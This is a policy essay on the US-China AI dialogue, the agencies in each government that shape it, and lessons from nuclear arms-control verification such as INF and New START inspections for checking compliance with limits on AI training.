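The November accounts differ most. Bessent described a mutual agreement about armed forces. Xinhua attributed a general principle to Xi, but did not mention military decisions or indicate that Trump had accepted the principle. Xi had already told Trump much the same in September, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). His principle is broad enough to include weapons, so the accounts do not contradict each other. But if an American official later accused China of breaking the Shenzhen agreement, Beijing could reply that its own record contains no such promise.

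Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general, while many researchers reserve the term for systems that surpass human ability. This difference matters less for now, but a legal text would need to define the term, since a duty to report "SI incidents" might otherwise cover almost every AI incident or almost none.

Translation adds another difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In the version on the government's website, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's "safety risks". In Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), published within the hour, the phrase was "security risks". An American safety researcher might hear a proposal about models that escape control, and an intelligence official might hear one about hackers and spies.

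### Did the dialogue meet in November?

The public record up to early December does not show whether the AI talks due in November took place. On 17 November, two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come. Neither Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session on AI. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, still gave November as the date of the next round. Bessent was in Shenzhen with Trump, so officials may have met without announcing it.

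The incident channel is just as obscure. In September Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later EconoTimes found that public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled these points privately. But company engineers are the most likely to notice an incident first, and they would need to know what to report and to whom.

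Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump will host in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's report lists tariff cuts and the fate of the two countries' trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting, but nothing on AI. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but the incident channel has no deadline.

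### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society blames much of this slow progress on what it calls the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who know best how to test AI models often lack the power to act on their findings, while officials with that power often cannot judge what a model can do. If two presidents endorse talks under these conditions, nobody below them can easily turn the endorsement into definitions, tests and instructions.

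The paper divides the work of governing frontier models into five functions: testing the models, reviewing them for threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, coordinating diplomacy and obtaining political approval. Asia Society finds that no American agency combines all five, and that China has the same problem.

That standard is demanding, and no American agency combined the equivalent functions in 1969 either, when Henry Kissinger's Verification Panel brought the departments together. It is fairer to ask whether people who can evaluate a frontier model help prepare the negotiating position of the official who can commit the government. Asia Society saw no settled process for that in mid-2026.

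### Washington's agencies

The Treasury has authority but not much expertise in AI. Bessent has Trump's confidence and a mandate to bargain with China, more so than the officials who went to Geneva did. But his department has not traditionally had a large role in AI policy, and he has only a small staff to coordinate the many agencies that want to be involved.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. Asia Society considers it the government's largest source of expertise in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. CAISI can recommend changes to a model but cannot stop its release.

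In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department then turned to Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. These events would have given a Chinese negotiator reason to doubt that CAISI's views carried much weight in Washington.

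The Commerce Department has more power than CAISI alone. In 2026 its export control officials ordered that foreign nationals should not use Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that foreign governments or criminals might get round its safeguards. Asia Society reports this order but also describes American authority over the monitoring and release of frontier models as practically non-existent. The order suggests that the government does have some authority, at least over foreign users' access. The department has both testers and officials with legal power, but they work in separate offices under the same secretary.

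The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, is the clearest exception to the theory. It has considerable AI expertise, and Asia Society says it has more bureaucratic weight than the other agencies competing to assess frontier models. Asia Society nevertheless doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the first stages of the dialogue. China would have good reason to suspect an NSA delegate of collecting secrets, and the NSA would not want to reveal what it knows, which would make the talks harder.

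The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, advises the president and heads the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. He played a large part in drafting the June executive order and has sought the leading role on frontier models. His staff specialise in network defence and attacks on infrastructure, but they do not evaluate models, and many of the dangers these models pose do not involve networks.

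The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have narrower but more useful knowledge. Since April 2024, they and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. They have also worked with Anthropic on a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and Anthropic is sharing the method with other developers.

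Asia Society suggests that weapons of this kind could be an early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants terrorists or other states to acquire them. Official Chinese guidance on AI safety also lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Cybersecurity would be harder to discuss, although it also looks like a common danger, because each government conducts cyber operations against the other and its experts would be discussing techniques that their own side might want to use. Even in the nuclear field, a detailed description of a test could reveal the knowledge that the test is meant to protect, so the laboratories would need to decide in advance what they could describe.

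The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, has mainly promoted American AI. Asia Society names Kratsios as a possible participant in the dialogue but finds little sign that he has worked on the governance of frontier models. The Wolf Amendment also restricts his office. Congress first passed it in 2011 and has renewed it through annual spending laws.

In the version for fiscal year 2024, Congress barred the science office, NASA and the National Space Council from using that law's funds to cooperate or coordinate bilaterally with China unless a later law specifically authorised it. The office may still go ahead with an activity if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that the activity carries no risk of giving China technology or information with implications for national or economic security, and involves no knowing contact with officials whom the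 United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. It must send the certification to the congressional appropriations committees and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity, with the agenda, main participants, time and place.

The amendment lets the science office attend multilateral meetings with Chinese officials, and it does not apply to the Treasury, the State Department or CAISI. But it would be hard to meet the "no risk" standard in a detailed exchange on testing frontier models, and impossible to give 30 days' notice of an emergency call. In 2011 the science office took part in talks with Chinese officials despite the restriction, relying on a Justice Department opinion that Congress could not limit the president's choice of negotiators in this way. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the science office had broken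 the law. Kratsios could therefore join the dialogue, but only with a certification or if he were willing to reopen that legal dispute.

At the State Department, AI is now the responsibility of the Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Marco Rubio created in his July 2025 reorganisation. The reorganisation separated the officials responsible for AI from those who know how to write and verify an arms agreement. Asia Society calls the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability the natural home for the arms control side of the talks, but Rubio had already merged that bureau into another. The American representatives named in published accounts of the New York talks come from the Treasury and the trade office. The State Department may have sent staff, but it did not lead the talks.

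### The executive order of June 2026

With his executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump tried to connect some of these agencies. National security agencies were to work with CAISI to devise a classified test of how well a model can find weaknesses in software, exploit them and attack critical infrastructure. A model that crosses a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then encourages the developer to give officials access for up to 30 days before release, so they can judge whether the model would help attackers more than defenders.

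The order narrows the gap by connecting CAISI's testers to agencies with more power. But developers may decline to take part, and the order mainly covers cyber risks, leaving biological weapons and loss of control over AI largely to other arrangements. The White House Accord that companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary.

Asia Society sees the order as a step towards treating frontier models like strategic weapons, and thinks it could inform later talks with China. But the order's threshold is secret, which limits its use in those talks. If the two governments wanted to define a serious incident by what a model can do, American officials would have to reveal part of a standard they classified to hide their own cyber abilities from rivals. They could set a separate, cruder threshold for the incident channel, but someone who knows the classified tests would have to help write it.

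### Beijing's agencies

China has more AI regulators than the United States and a stronger power over the release of AI products. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs a registration system that most generative AI services must pass, and it requires security assessments from developers of large language models. No American agency has an equivalent power. But CAC mainly regulates online information, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. Its skill at finding forbidden political content may not extend to identifying models that could help design a pathogen.

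| Body | Authority | Knowledge of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Represents China abroad but cannot direct the other ministries | Relies on outside experts |
| CAC | Registers AI services and regulates content, algorithms and data | Draws on technical bodies for security assessments |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Has affiliated research institutes |
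| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and computing infrastructure | Little focus on model safety |
| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Intelligence, policing and network protection | Strong in cybersecurity |
| People's Liberation Army | Military use of AI | Cyber skills, and teams that track commercial advances |
| CnAISDA | None | Some members test models, but the network does not |

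Under CAC's guidance, China's cybersecurity standards committee and the national computer emergency centre issued an AI safety framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The second version includes a system for grading risks and covers loss of control, as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Asia Society considers it the nearest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. American negotiators could start there to find out what their Chinese counterparts mean by a serious incident.

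The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions and, unlike CAISI, has no testing role of its own. Its founders presented it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, with support from senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy would be an awkward partner because the US government has placed it on a trade blacklist. CnAISDA seems to have good relations with leading Chinese developers, but Asia Society sees no sign that its experts work as closely with companies' models as CAISI's do.

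Asia Society worries that a Chinese network and a US agency will make poor partners. The nuclear talks suggest this mismatch can be overcome, since Moscow negotiated through an interagency working group and had no counterpart to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. China may need a similar working group more than a copy of CAISI.

The party's commissions rank above the ministries, and senior leaders use them to coordinate policy and settle disputes. Xi chairs the commissions for the armed forces, national security and cyberspace. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds positions in the security and cyberspace commissions, so warnings about AI from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can reach the top leadership quickly. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, helps direct AI and semiconductor programmes through the science and technology commission. Military assessments reach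 the leadership through a separate channel. Asia Society argues that Xi has divided responsibility for AI among his colleagues instead of giving it all to one of them.

This division limits what He Lifeng can agree to. As a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, he far outranks the officials who went to Geneva. He oversees finance and the trade talks and has allies in the planning commission, but the security services and the army do not answer to him. He could probably arrange a meeting between Chinese and American experts on model testing, but a promise about military AI would need approval from commissions that others control and, in practice, from Xi.

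The Foreign Ministry still speaks publicly for China on AI diplomacy. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September that China was ready to continue the intergovernmental dialogue with Washington, but insisted on the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Beijing has also promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization. It may therefore bring proposals from the UN or that organization into the bilateral talks, or move difficult questions from those talks to forums where it has more allies.

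### Bureaucracy or mistrust?

Events since July have made parts of Asia Society's paper out of date. Washington has now published its own account of the dialogue, and both governments have placed the talks under senior officials with access to their presidents. The understanding reached in Lima is no longer the only one. These changes narrow the gap in authority, but they don't show that technical experts have gained a larger role. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would require CAISI or the nuclear laboratories on the American side, and the published accounts of the September talks mention neither.

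Asia Society argues that bureaucracy may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust between the two countries, because divided agencies can keep talks from producing results even when leaders want them to succeed. It accepts that mistrust and strategic competition are fundamental, and there is plenty of evidence of mistrust. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and after it Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. In its editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for AI cooperation while limiting technology exports.

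Mistrust can also turn technical questions into political ones. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety properly without access to it, and American officials may hear this as a request for American technology. When CAISI works closely with American companies, Chinese officials may conclude that those companies have become part of the US security state. Better staffing would not remove either suspicion, and closer links between CAISI and the NSA could make China's worse.

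Yet mistrust alone does not prevent detailed work. The two governments' new Board of Trade has a defined task, which is to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Its officials met by video on 13 November, and a working group on agriculture will follow. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng quotes, calls farm trade relatively easy compared with AI and chip controls, and thinks early results could build trust. The comparison has limits, because showing a rival how to test an advanced model might help its army, while selling it soybeans does not. Still, the AI negotiators lack an agreed definition of an incident and a known office to report one, whereas trade officials know what a tariff is and have departments that can change it.

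A lack of political will seems to explain more than mistrust or bureaucracy. Choosing an office to answer an emergency line takes little technical skill and reveals few secrets, so a president who considered it urgent could do it in a day. Political decisions also weakened CAISI, as the White House removed Burns and administration officials halted the centre's publications. Richard Nixon's White House set up the Verification Panel in 1969, about four months before the first strategic arms talks opened, although Washington and Moscow trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now.

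Political will alone would not produce an agreement on common tests. CAISI has the staff to begin work on one, while China would have to choose among several institutes and give one of them access to companies and classified information. The membership of the next delegations should therefore be more informative than another joint statement. Asia Society is watching for Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, on the Chinese team. A CAISI official alongside Bessent on the US team would be an equally useful sign.

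## Who watches the rival, judges compliance and answers a breach?

Once a nuclear agreement is in force, American intelligence agencies collect and analyse evidence about the other side. Officials led by the State Department judge whether the other side is complying, and the president decides how to respond to a violation.

More offices take part than that outline suggests. An official history of INF Treaty inspections, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the Reagan administration divided the work in December 1987. The State Department would pass messages between the two governments, and a new Defense Department organisation would carry out inspections. An official attached to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) would represent the United States on a joint commission for disputes. Other agencies would supply and analyse information about Soviet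 compliance, National Security Council committees would debate what it meant, and the president and his senior advisers would decide.

Assigning monitoring, compliance judgments and responses to different officials protects the evidence from people with a stake in the finding. A treaty's negotiators may overlook a violation, and its opponents may be too ready to see one. Intelligence analysts can report what a satellite photographed and leave the meaning of a clause to lawyers and policy officials, who know more about it. Only the president can weigh a violation against everything else the country wants from its rival.

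The separation is incomplete. The State Department relies on the intelligence agencies for its facts, and it needs the director of national intelligence to agree before it can issue its annual compliance report (U.S. State Department, 2024). That gives officials several chances to influence the result. Yleem Poblete, who ran the department's verification bureau in Donald Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2025 that some had done so. She alleged that staff had manipulated the clearance process, including over the compliance report's coverage of Iran, and that department lawyers had reversed language already approved. She also complained that intelligence agencies had passed on the findings of international organisations instead of supplying American intelligence. Poblete was a party to these disputes and gave few details, but her account shows how a finding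 can change after analysts write it and before it reaches the secretary.

Officials can also find violations too readily. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The accusation failed to convince many friendly governments, and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, traces their later distrust of American evidence partly to it. He adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. During Trump's first term, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* accused the department of assigning blame on little evidence while the administration was abandoning arms agreements.

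### An inspection agency built after the signing

The United States had been asking Moscow for on-site inspections for more than thirty years but had almost no practice in carrying them out. In 1987 it conducted only one under the Stockholm Document, a European agreement that let small teams observe large military exercises, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*. The INF Treaty then gave it the right to send ten-person teams to about 130 Soviet missile sites within 60 days.

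On 1 December 1987, a week before the INF Treaty was signed, a task force of ten people began planning how to carry out its inspections. Their leader, Brigadier General Eugene Daniel, recalled that there was no money, "no people for a new agency, no structure". Under guidelines from Colin Powell, then Reagan's national security adviser, a new organisation would inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors, while the existing process for judging compliance would stay as it was (Federation of American Scientists, *Critical Months, Intense Preparations*).

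Powell left open whether the organisation should belong to the Defense Department or to ACDA. The State Department and ACDA wanted a larger role, but ACDA had 188 employees and a budget of $29 million, while the Defense Department had 3.3 million people and $293 billion. The task force concluded that ACDA would have to borrow defence staff for up to three years. The service chiefs were also uneasy about Soviet inspectors on their bases. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that the Pentagon won control of the organisation, though the organisation's three deputy directors came from ACDA, the State Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation.

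Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) on 15 January 1988, and the Defense Department established it eleven days later. Its first 40 staff started work on 8 February in a vacant office at the Coast Guard's headquarters. Planners expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

The Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspection Agency and INF Treaty Chronology* records what happened next. In March the agency's director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, led technical talks in Moscow with his Soviet counterpart, General Vladimir Medvedev. Between 15 April and 9 June his staff rehearsed inspections at 31 American missile facilities. On 21 May the two governments exchanged corrected lists of site coordinates and missile dimensions. The treaty entered into force on 1 June, and the first American inspectors landed in Moscow on 1 July.

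By the end of August, American teams had completed 133 inspections and Soviet teams 31. After three years, the Americans had conducted 421 inspections and watched the destruction of 1,846 Soviet missiles. The Soviets had conducted 207 and watched the destruction of 846 American missiles.

### Did inspection capacity have to come first?

OSIA is good evidence that a government can build an inspection organisation after signing an agreement. It went from a presidential order to its first inspection in 24 weeks. The Soviet Union similarly set up a centre under Medvedev in its Defence Ministry, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

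But the agency could draw on existing expertise. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some of its first recruits had commanded units armed with the banned missiles, served as attachés in Moscow or helped negotiate the treaty in Geneva, and others were trained Russian linguists. Lajoie spoke Russian and had led the American military mission that watched Soviet forces in East Germany. The Defense Department had also commissioned research on verification years earlier, including Baker, Hart and Doherty's *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, written under a 1983 contract.

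The agency also had more time to prepare than the planners expected. Some experts had predicted that the treaty would enter into force on 1 April, with inspections possible from 1 May. The agency was still rehearsing on 9 June, so it might not have been ready if the Senate had acted faster.

A government could recruit AI inspectors in a few months and still have no instrument to give them. Equipment also took longer than people at Votkinsk, a missile plant in the Urals. American inspectors began watching its gates in July 1988, but their X-ray system for examining cargo did not start working until March 1990. They also had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how specialists developed a detector that told the two apart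 by the neutrons coming from their warheads. The paper argues that AI still lacks a comparable measurement that experts on both sides could check against an objective standard.

The new agency's inspectors would also collect military and industrial intelligence during their visits, and its escorts would watch for Soviet spying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance* (1988). The State Department insisted on sending at least one diplomat with each team. A host that expects its visitors to spy has good reason to restrict what they see, even if it has nothing illegal to hide.

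The agency was already in place for later treaties. In June 1990 President George H. W. Bush assigned it to inspect nuclear tests and authorised it to prepare for two still unsigned agreements, one on conventional forces in Europe and the other on strategic nuclear weapons. The U.S. Congress warned in a statute that new agreements could soon need more verification staff with the right technical and language skills than the government had, and proposed that the agency keep a database of qualified people.

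By 1998 the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) was responsible for nine major treaties. On 1 October that year Defense Secretary William Cohen merged it into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), along with the department's nuclear weapons specialists, its export licence reviewers and a programme that helped former Soviet states dismantle weapons. *Creating the Defense Threat Reduction Agency* (Harahan and Bennett, 2002) traces the merger to fear of terrorists with chemical or biological weapons and to the military's fading interest in nuclear expertise. John Hamre, Cohen's deputy, thought OSIA had the most creative culture of the merged organisations but too little technical knowledge.

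The merger put inspectors and weapons scientists in one agency of nearly 2,000 people, where inspection became one of several missions. Cohen had first announced the body as the Threat Reduction and Treaty Compliance Agency, but planners dropped "Treaty Compliance" from the name. Lajoie, by then retired, led the committee that worked out the details.

### New START from day to day

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), the two governments exchanged a database of these weapons' locations, numbers and technical characteristics, and updated it twice a year. Each missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier, so inspectors could check the weapon in front of them against the database.

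Between updates, each side notified the other of changes, such as moving a missile into storage or sending a heavy bomber abroad for more than 24 hours. The messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one at the State Department and one in Moscow. The American centre opened in February 1988, and by May the two could exchange INF Treaty notices in English and Russian. The centres handled more than 1,000 New START notifications in the first six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Hits 1,000 Notifications* (2011), and 1,800 in the first year, or about five a day. At that pace the total would have passed 21,000 by February 2023, when Russia stopped sending them.

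Each government could carry out 18 inspections a year. The U.S. State Department classed ten as "Type One" visits, to bases with deployed weapons, and eight as "Type Two" visits, to sites with only non-deployed ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START* (2012) reported that both governments used all 18 in the first year. At that rate, they would have carried out 324 inspections between them in the nine years before inspections stopped.

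On a Type One visit to a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. Suppose one Russian missile in ten carried more warheads than Russia had declared, and American inspectors chose at random. A single inspection would have a 10 per cent chance of finding an overloaded missile. Ten inspections in a year would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one. Ten inspections a year could therefore make systematic cheating risky, but inspectors would probably miss a few extra warheads on one or two missiles.

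Disagreements went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. It first met in April 2011. Much of its work was technical, such as settling for how many test launches the two sides would exchange telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight.

The commission followed a model that began with the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty on missile defences and its companion agreement set up in 1972. The INF Treaty had a similar body, the Special Verification Commission, whose members signed an agreement on inspection and elimination procedures in December 1989. Such commissions let officials correct a mistake or clear up an ambiguity without a public accusation. Critics see this privacy as a way to hide violations. Roberts quotes a US defence secretary who called the 1972 commission "a diplomatic carpet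 under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

### How the checking stopped

In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused New START inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia had last announced an inspection on 25 February. By June 2022 the United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors again, but in August Russia refused to accept an American team, according to the U.S. State Department (2023). In November Russia postponed a meeting of the commission, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and in January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in violation of the treaty.

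President Vladimir Putin announced in February that Russia was suspending the treaty, and on 28 February Russia stopped sending data and notifications. Russia rejected a US proposal for an emergency session of the commission. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid, but it withheld its own data update in March and stopped sending notifications on 1 June, calling both steps lawful countermeasures.

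Russia promised to keep to New START's numerical limits, but American officials lacked the information they needed to judge whether it did. In the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), officials had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. They thought it had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. They could not certify compliance, but they did not find that Russia's breaches threatened American national security.

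Satellites could not replace the inspections, because they can find a missile base but cannot count the warheads inside a missile. The State Department accepted that even renewed inspections would not have removed all doubt about the exact number. Still, the loss of inspections mattered most when the two sides were close to the limit, because a small violation would look the same as compliance from space.

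The Senate required that judgement when it approved New START. The president had to certify Russian compliance by 31 January each year or explain in detail why he could not. In 2011 President Barack Obama delegated the task of reporting to the secretary of state, who passed it on to an under secretary six weeks later.

A separate law requires a general compliance report by 15 April each year. According to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the secretary of state writes it with the intelligence chief's agreement, after consulting the defence and energy secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It must also cover American compliance, which the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) addresses first.

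These deadlines make it harder for an administration to ignore a problem, since officials have to write something about it each year. They also give Congress, which funds the agencies involved, something to question officials about. But officials can meet a deadline without giving a clear answer, as the INF dispute showed.

### Two violations, and how long each took

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a large, fixed building on a site that the ABM Treaty prohibited. The United States found it in 1983, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989. It dismantled enough of the radar to make it useless.

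The INF missile was harder to identify because it was small and mobile, and its legality depended on its range. Russia began testing it in 2008. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001, after thirteen years, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, said at a symposium published as *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (Trachtenberg, 2026) that the United States learned of the tests not long after they began. But the Obama administration did not publicly declare a violation until 2014. By early 2017 Russia was deploying the missile. The Trump administration started research on American missiles of the same class and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

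| Step | Krasnoyarsk radar | Russia's INF missile |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1983 | Soon after the first tests in 2008 |
| Public US finding | 1984 | 2014 |
| Main US response | Repeated demands to dismantle it | Diplomatic protests, then missile research from 2017 |
| Outcome | Soviet admission in 1989 | US withdrawal in 2019 |
| From finding to outcome | About five years | About five years |
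| From detection to outcome | About six years | About ten years |

The two cases differed most in how long Washington took to make a finding, even though American intelligence noticed both activities fairly quickly. After the finding, both cases took about the same time.

Ford calls the INF delay disgraceful and blames leaders who wanted arms control too much to admit that it was failing. He served in the administration that withdrew, so he was also defending its decision. He says the British, French and German governments long resisted the American finding because they feared it would end the treaty. Their fear was reasonable, since the finding eventually led to withdrawal. Russia then had no legal limit on missiles it was already deploying. But waiting did not save the treaty, and it gave Russia time to turn a test programme into a deployed weapon.

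The Krasnoyarsk case divided Americans differently. The Reagan and Bush administrations both insisted that the Soviet Union remove the radar. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, thought the argument over Soviet violations had become about legal trivia and distracted from the condition of America's own forces after two decades of arms control. Roberts describes a wider debate in which some opponents of arms control treated every violation as proof that treaties were dangerous, while some supporters dismissed real violations as inventions by people who wanted to destroy the treaties.

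Susan Koch, a former arms control official, compared Krasnoyarsk with German breaches of the Versailles Treaty, Iraq's defiance of United Nations disarmament demands and North Korea's nuclear programme. Krasnoyarsk was the only one of the four that ended well. Koch credits this partly to American persistence and partly to luck, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington and wanted to show that he controlled his military. She also thinks it helped that the ABM Treaty had only two parties, because allies would probably not have kept up the demand for more than six years.

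Such delays would be more dangerous with AI. A half-finished radar could do no harm while diplomats argued about it, and the Soviet Union could still take it apart in 1989. A government that discovered a secret AI training run might have only months before the rival finished the model and could make copies of it. An agreement on training would need a way to decide within weeks whether a party had broken it.

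### Iklé's question

In January 1961, when governments were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, Fred Iklé argued in the Foreign Affairs article "After Detection—What?" that they were neglecting how to respond to a violation once they had detected it. He reasoned that a country that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can discourage or survive the response. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), had worked out the argument the year before in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960).

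Iklé doubted that world opinion would help much, since the public soon forgets. He also doubted that the injured country would keep up economic sanctions if they got in the way of other policies. That left military measures, and he distinguished those that only restored the balance from those that left the cheat worse off. If the injured country only restores the balance, he wrote, the cheat reasons "heads you lose, tails we're even".

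Suppose a country that cheats gains G if it goes undetected and loses C if it is caught, and the chance of detection is p. The country gains on average by cheating when (1 − p)G is greater than pC. If the response only restores the earlier balance, C is zero, and cheating is worthwhile whenever detection is less than certain. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the injured country would have to impose a loss greater than one ninth of G to deter the cheat. With a 50 per cent chance, the loss would have to exceed G. Better monitoring therefore reduces the punishment a government must threaten, but it cannot replace punishment. This calculation also assumes an immediate response. If the response takes ten years, as it did with the INF missile, the cheat keeps some of its gain even when it is caught.

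In Koch's account, the Soviet leadership expected the United States to detect the Krasnoyarsk radar but built it anyway, because it assumed that Washington would not insist on compliance. This fits the theory closely. The US countermeasures of 2023 were restorative in Iklé's sense. The United States withheld the same kinds of data that Russia was withholding, which put the two sides on equal terms but gave Russia little reason to resume inspections.

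Iklé's theory leaves out the possibility that a country may have no reason to cheat, but a government cannot assume that a rival's motives will stay the same for the life of an agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* (1988) argued that the Soviet Union's lack of motive would protect the INF Treaty better than inspections could, because Moscow could aim permitted long-range missiles at the same targets as the banned ones. That seemed persuasive while Moscow was destroying its missiles, but twenty years later Russia evidently saw enough use in a medium-range missile to test one.

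Roberts found in 2001 that governments had many more tools for answering a breach than Iklé had imagined, including specialised commissions and multilateral sanctions. But he could point to few cases where these tools had restored compliance without a change of regime. He thought building an inspection system had proved easier than maintaining the will to act on its results.

Punishing a breach requires a country to spend money and take risks. Iklé wrote that governments had to show they would spend more on defence and accept the risk of a faster arms race. When the United States accused Russia of breaching the INF Treaty in 2014, it did not have a missile of the banned type ready, and it began research on one only after Trump took office. The treaty banned testing and deployment but allowed research, so the United States could have begun preparing a response long before it needed one.

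## What would an AI agreement ask the verifying agencies to do?

Agencies checking a limit on AI training would spend most of their effort on the computers used for training. New START inspectors counted warheads, which are lasting physical objects, but a training run may finish within a month. It leaves behind a file of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and that file is small enough to carry out of the building.

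*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper led by researchers at RAND, builds its scheme on declarations. Companies would tell a verifying agency which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. The agency would then have to establish four things:

- The declared jobs ran as the company described them.
- Those jobs obeyed the rules.
- Known data centres did no large jobs on the side.
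- Nobody is hiding a data centre.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If an agency has a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build a hidden data centre, and the stronger check on declarations will make no difference.

### The methods and the people to run them

One approach, which shows more of what a chip computed than any other, is to have the chip certify its own jobs. Many AI chips already have secure boot, which stops a chip from running unapproved system software. Some also have Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing that data to each other. A chip with strong versions of both could sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model.

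A government would rely on chips that its rival owns and may have designed. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities across its own and AMD's versions of these features. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. To check the chips, the government would need hardware security engineers who can scan a chip, strip it layer by layer and compare it with its design.

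Separate devices avoid some of this trouble, because both governments can examine a simple sensor more easily than an advanced chip. A network tap copies samples of the data passing between chips, and a power meter shows how heavily the chips are being used. Analysts can then rerun random pieces of a declared job and check whether they get the declared result. They would do this in a trusted cluster, a small data centre where the inspecting side controls the machines and the host controls what information leaves. These measurements have a margin of error, and narrowing it could take one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices.

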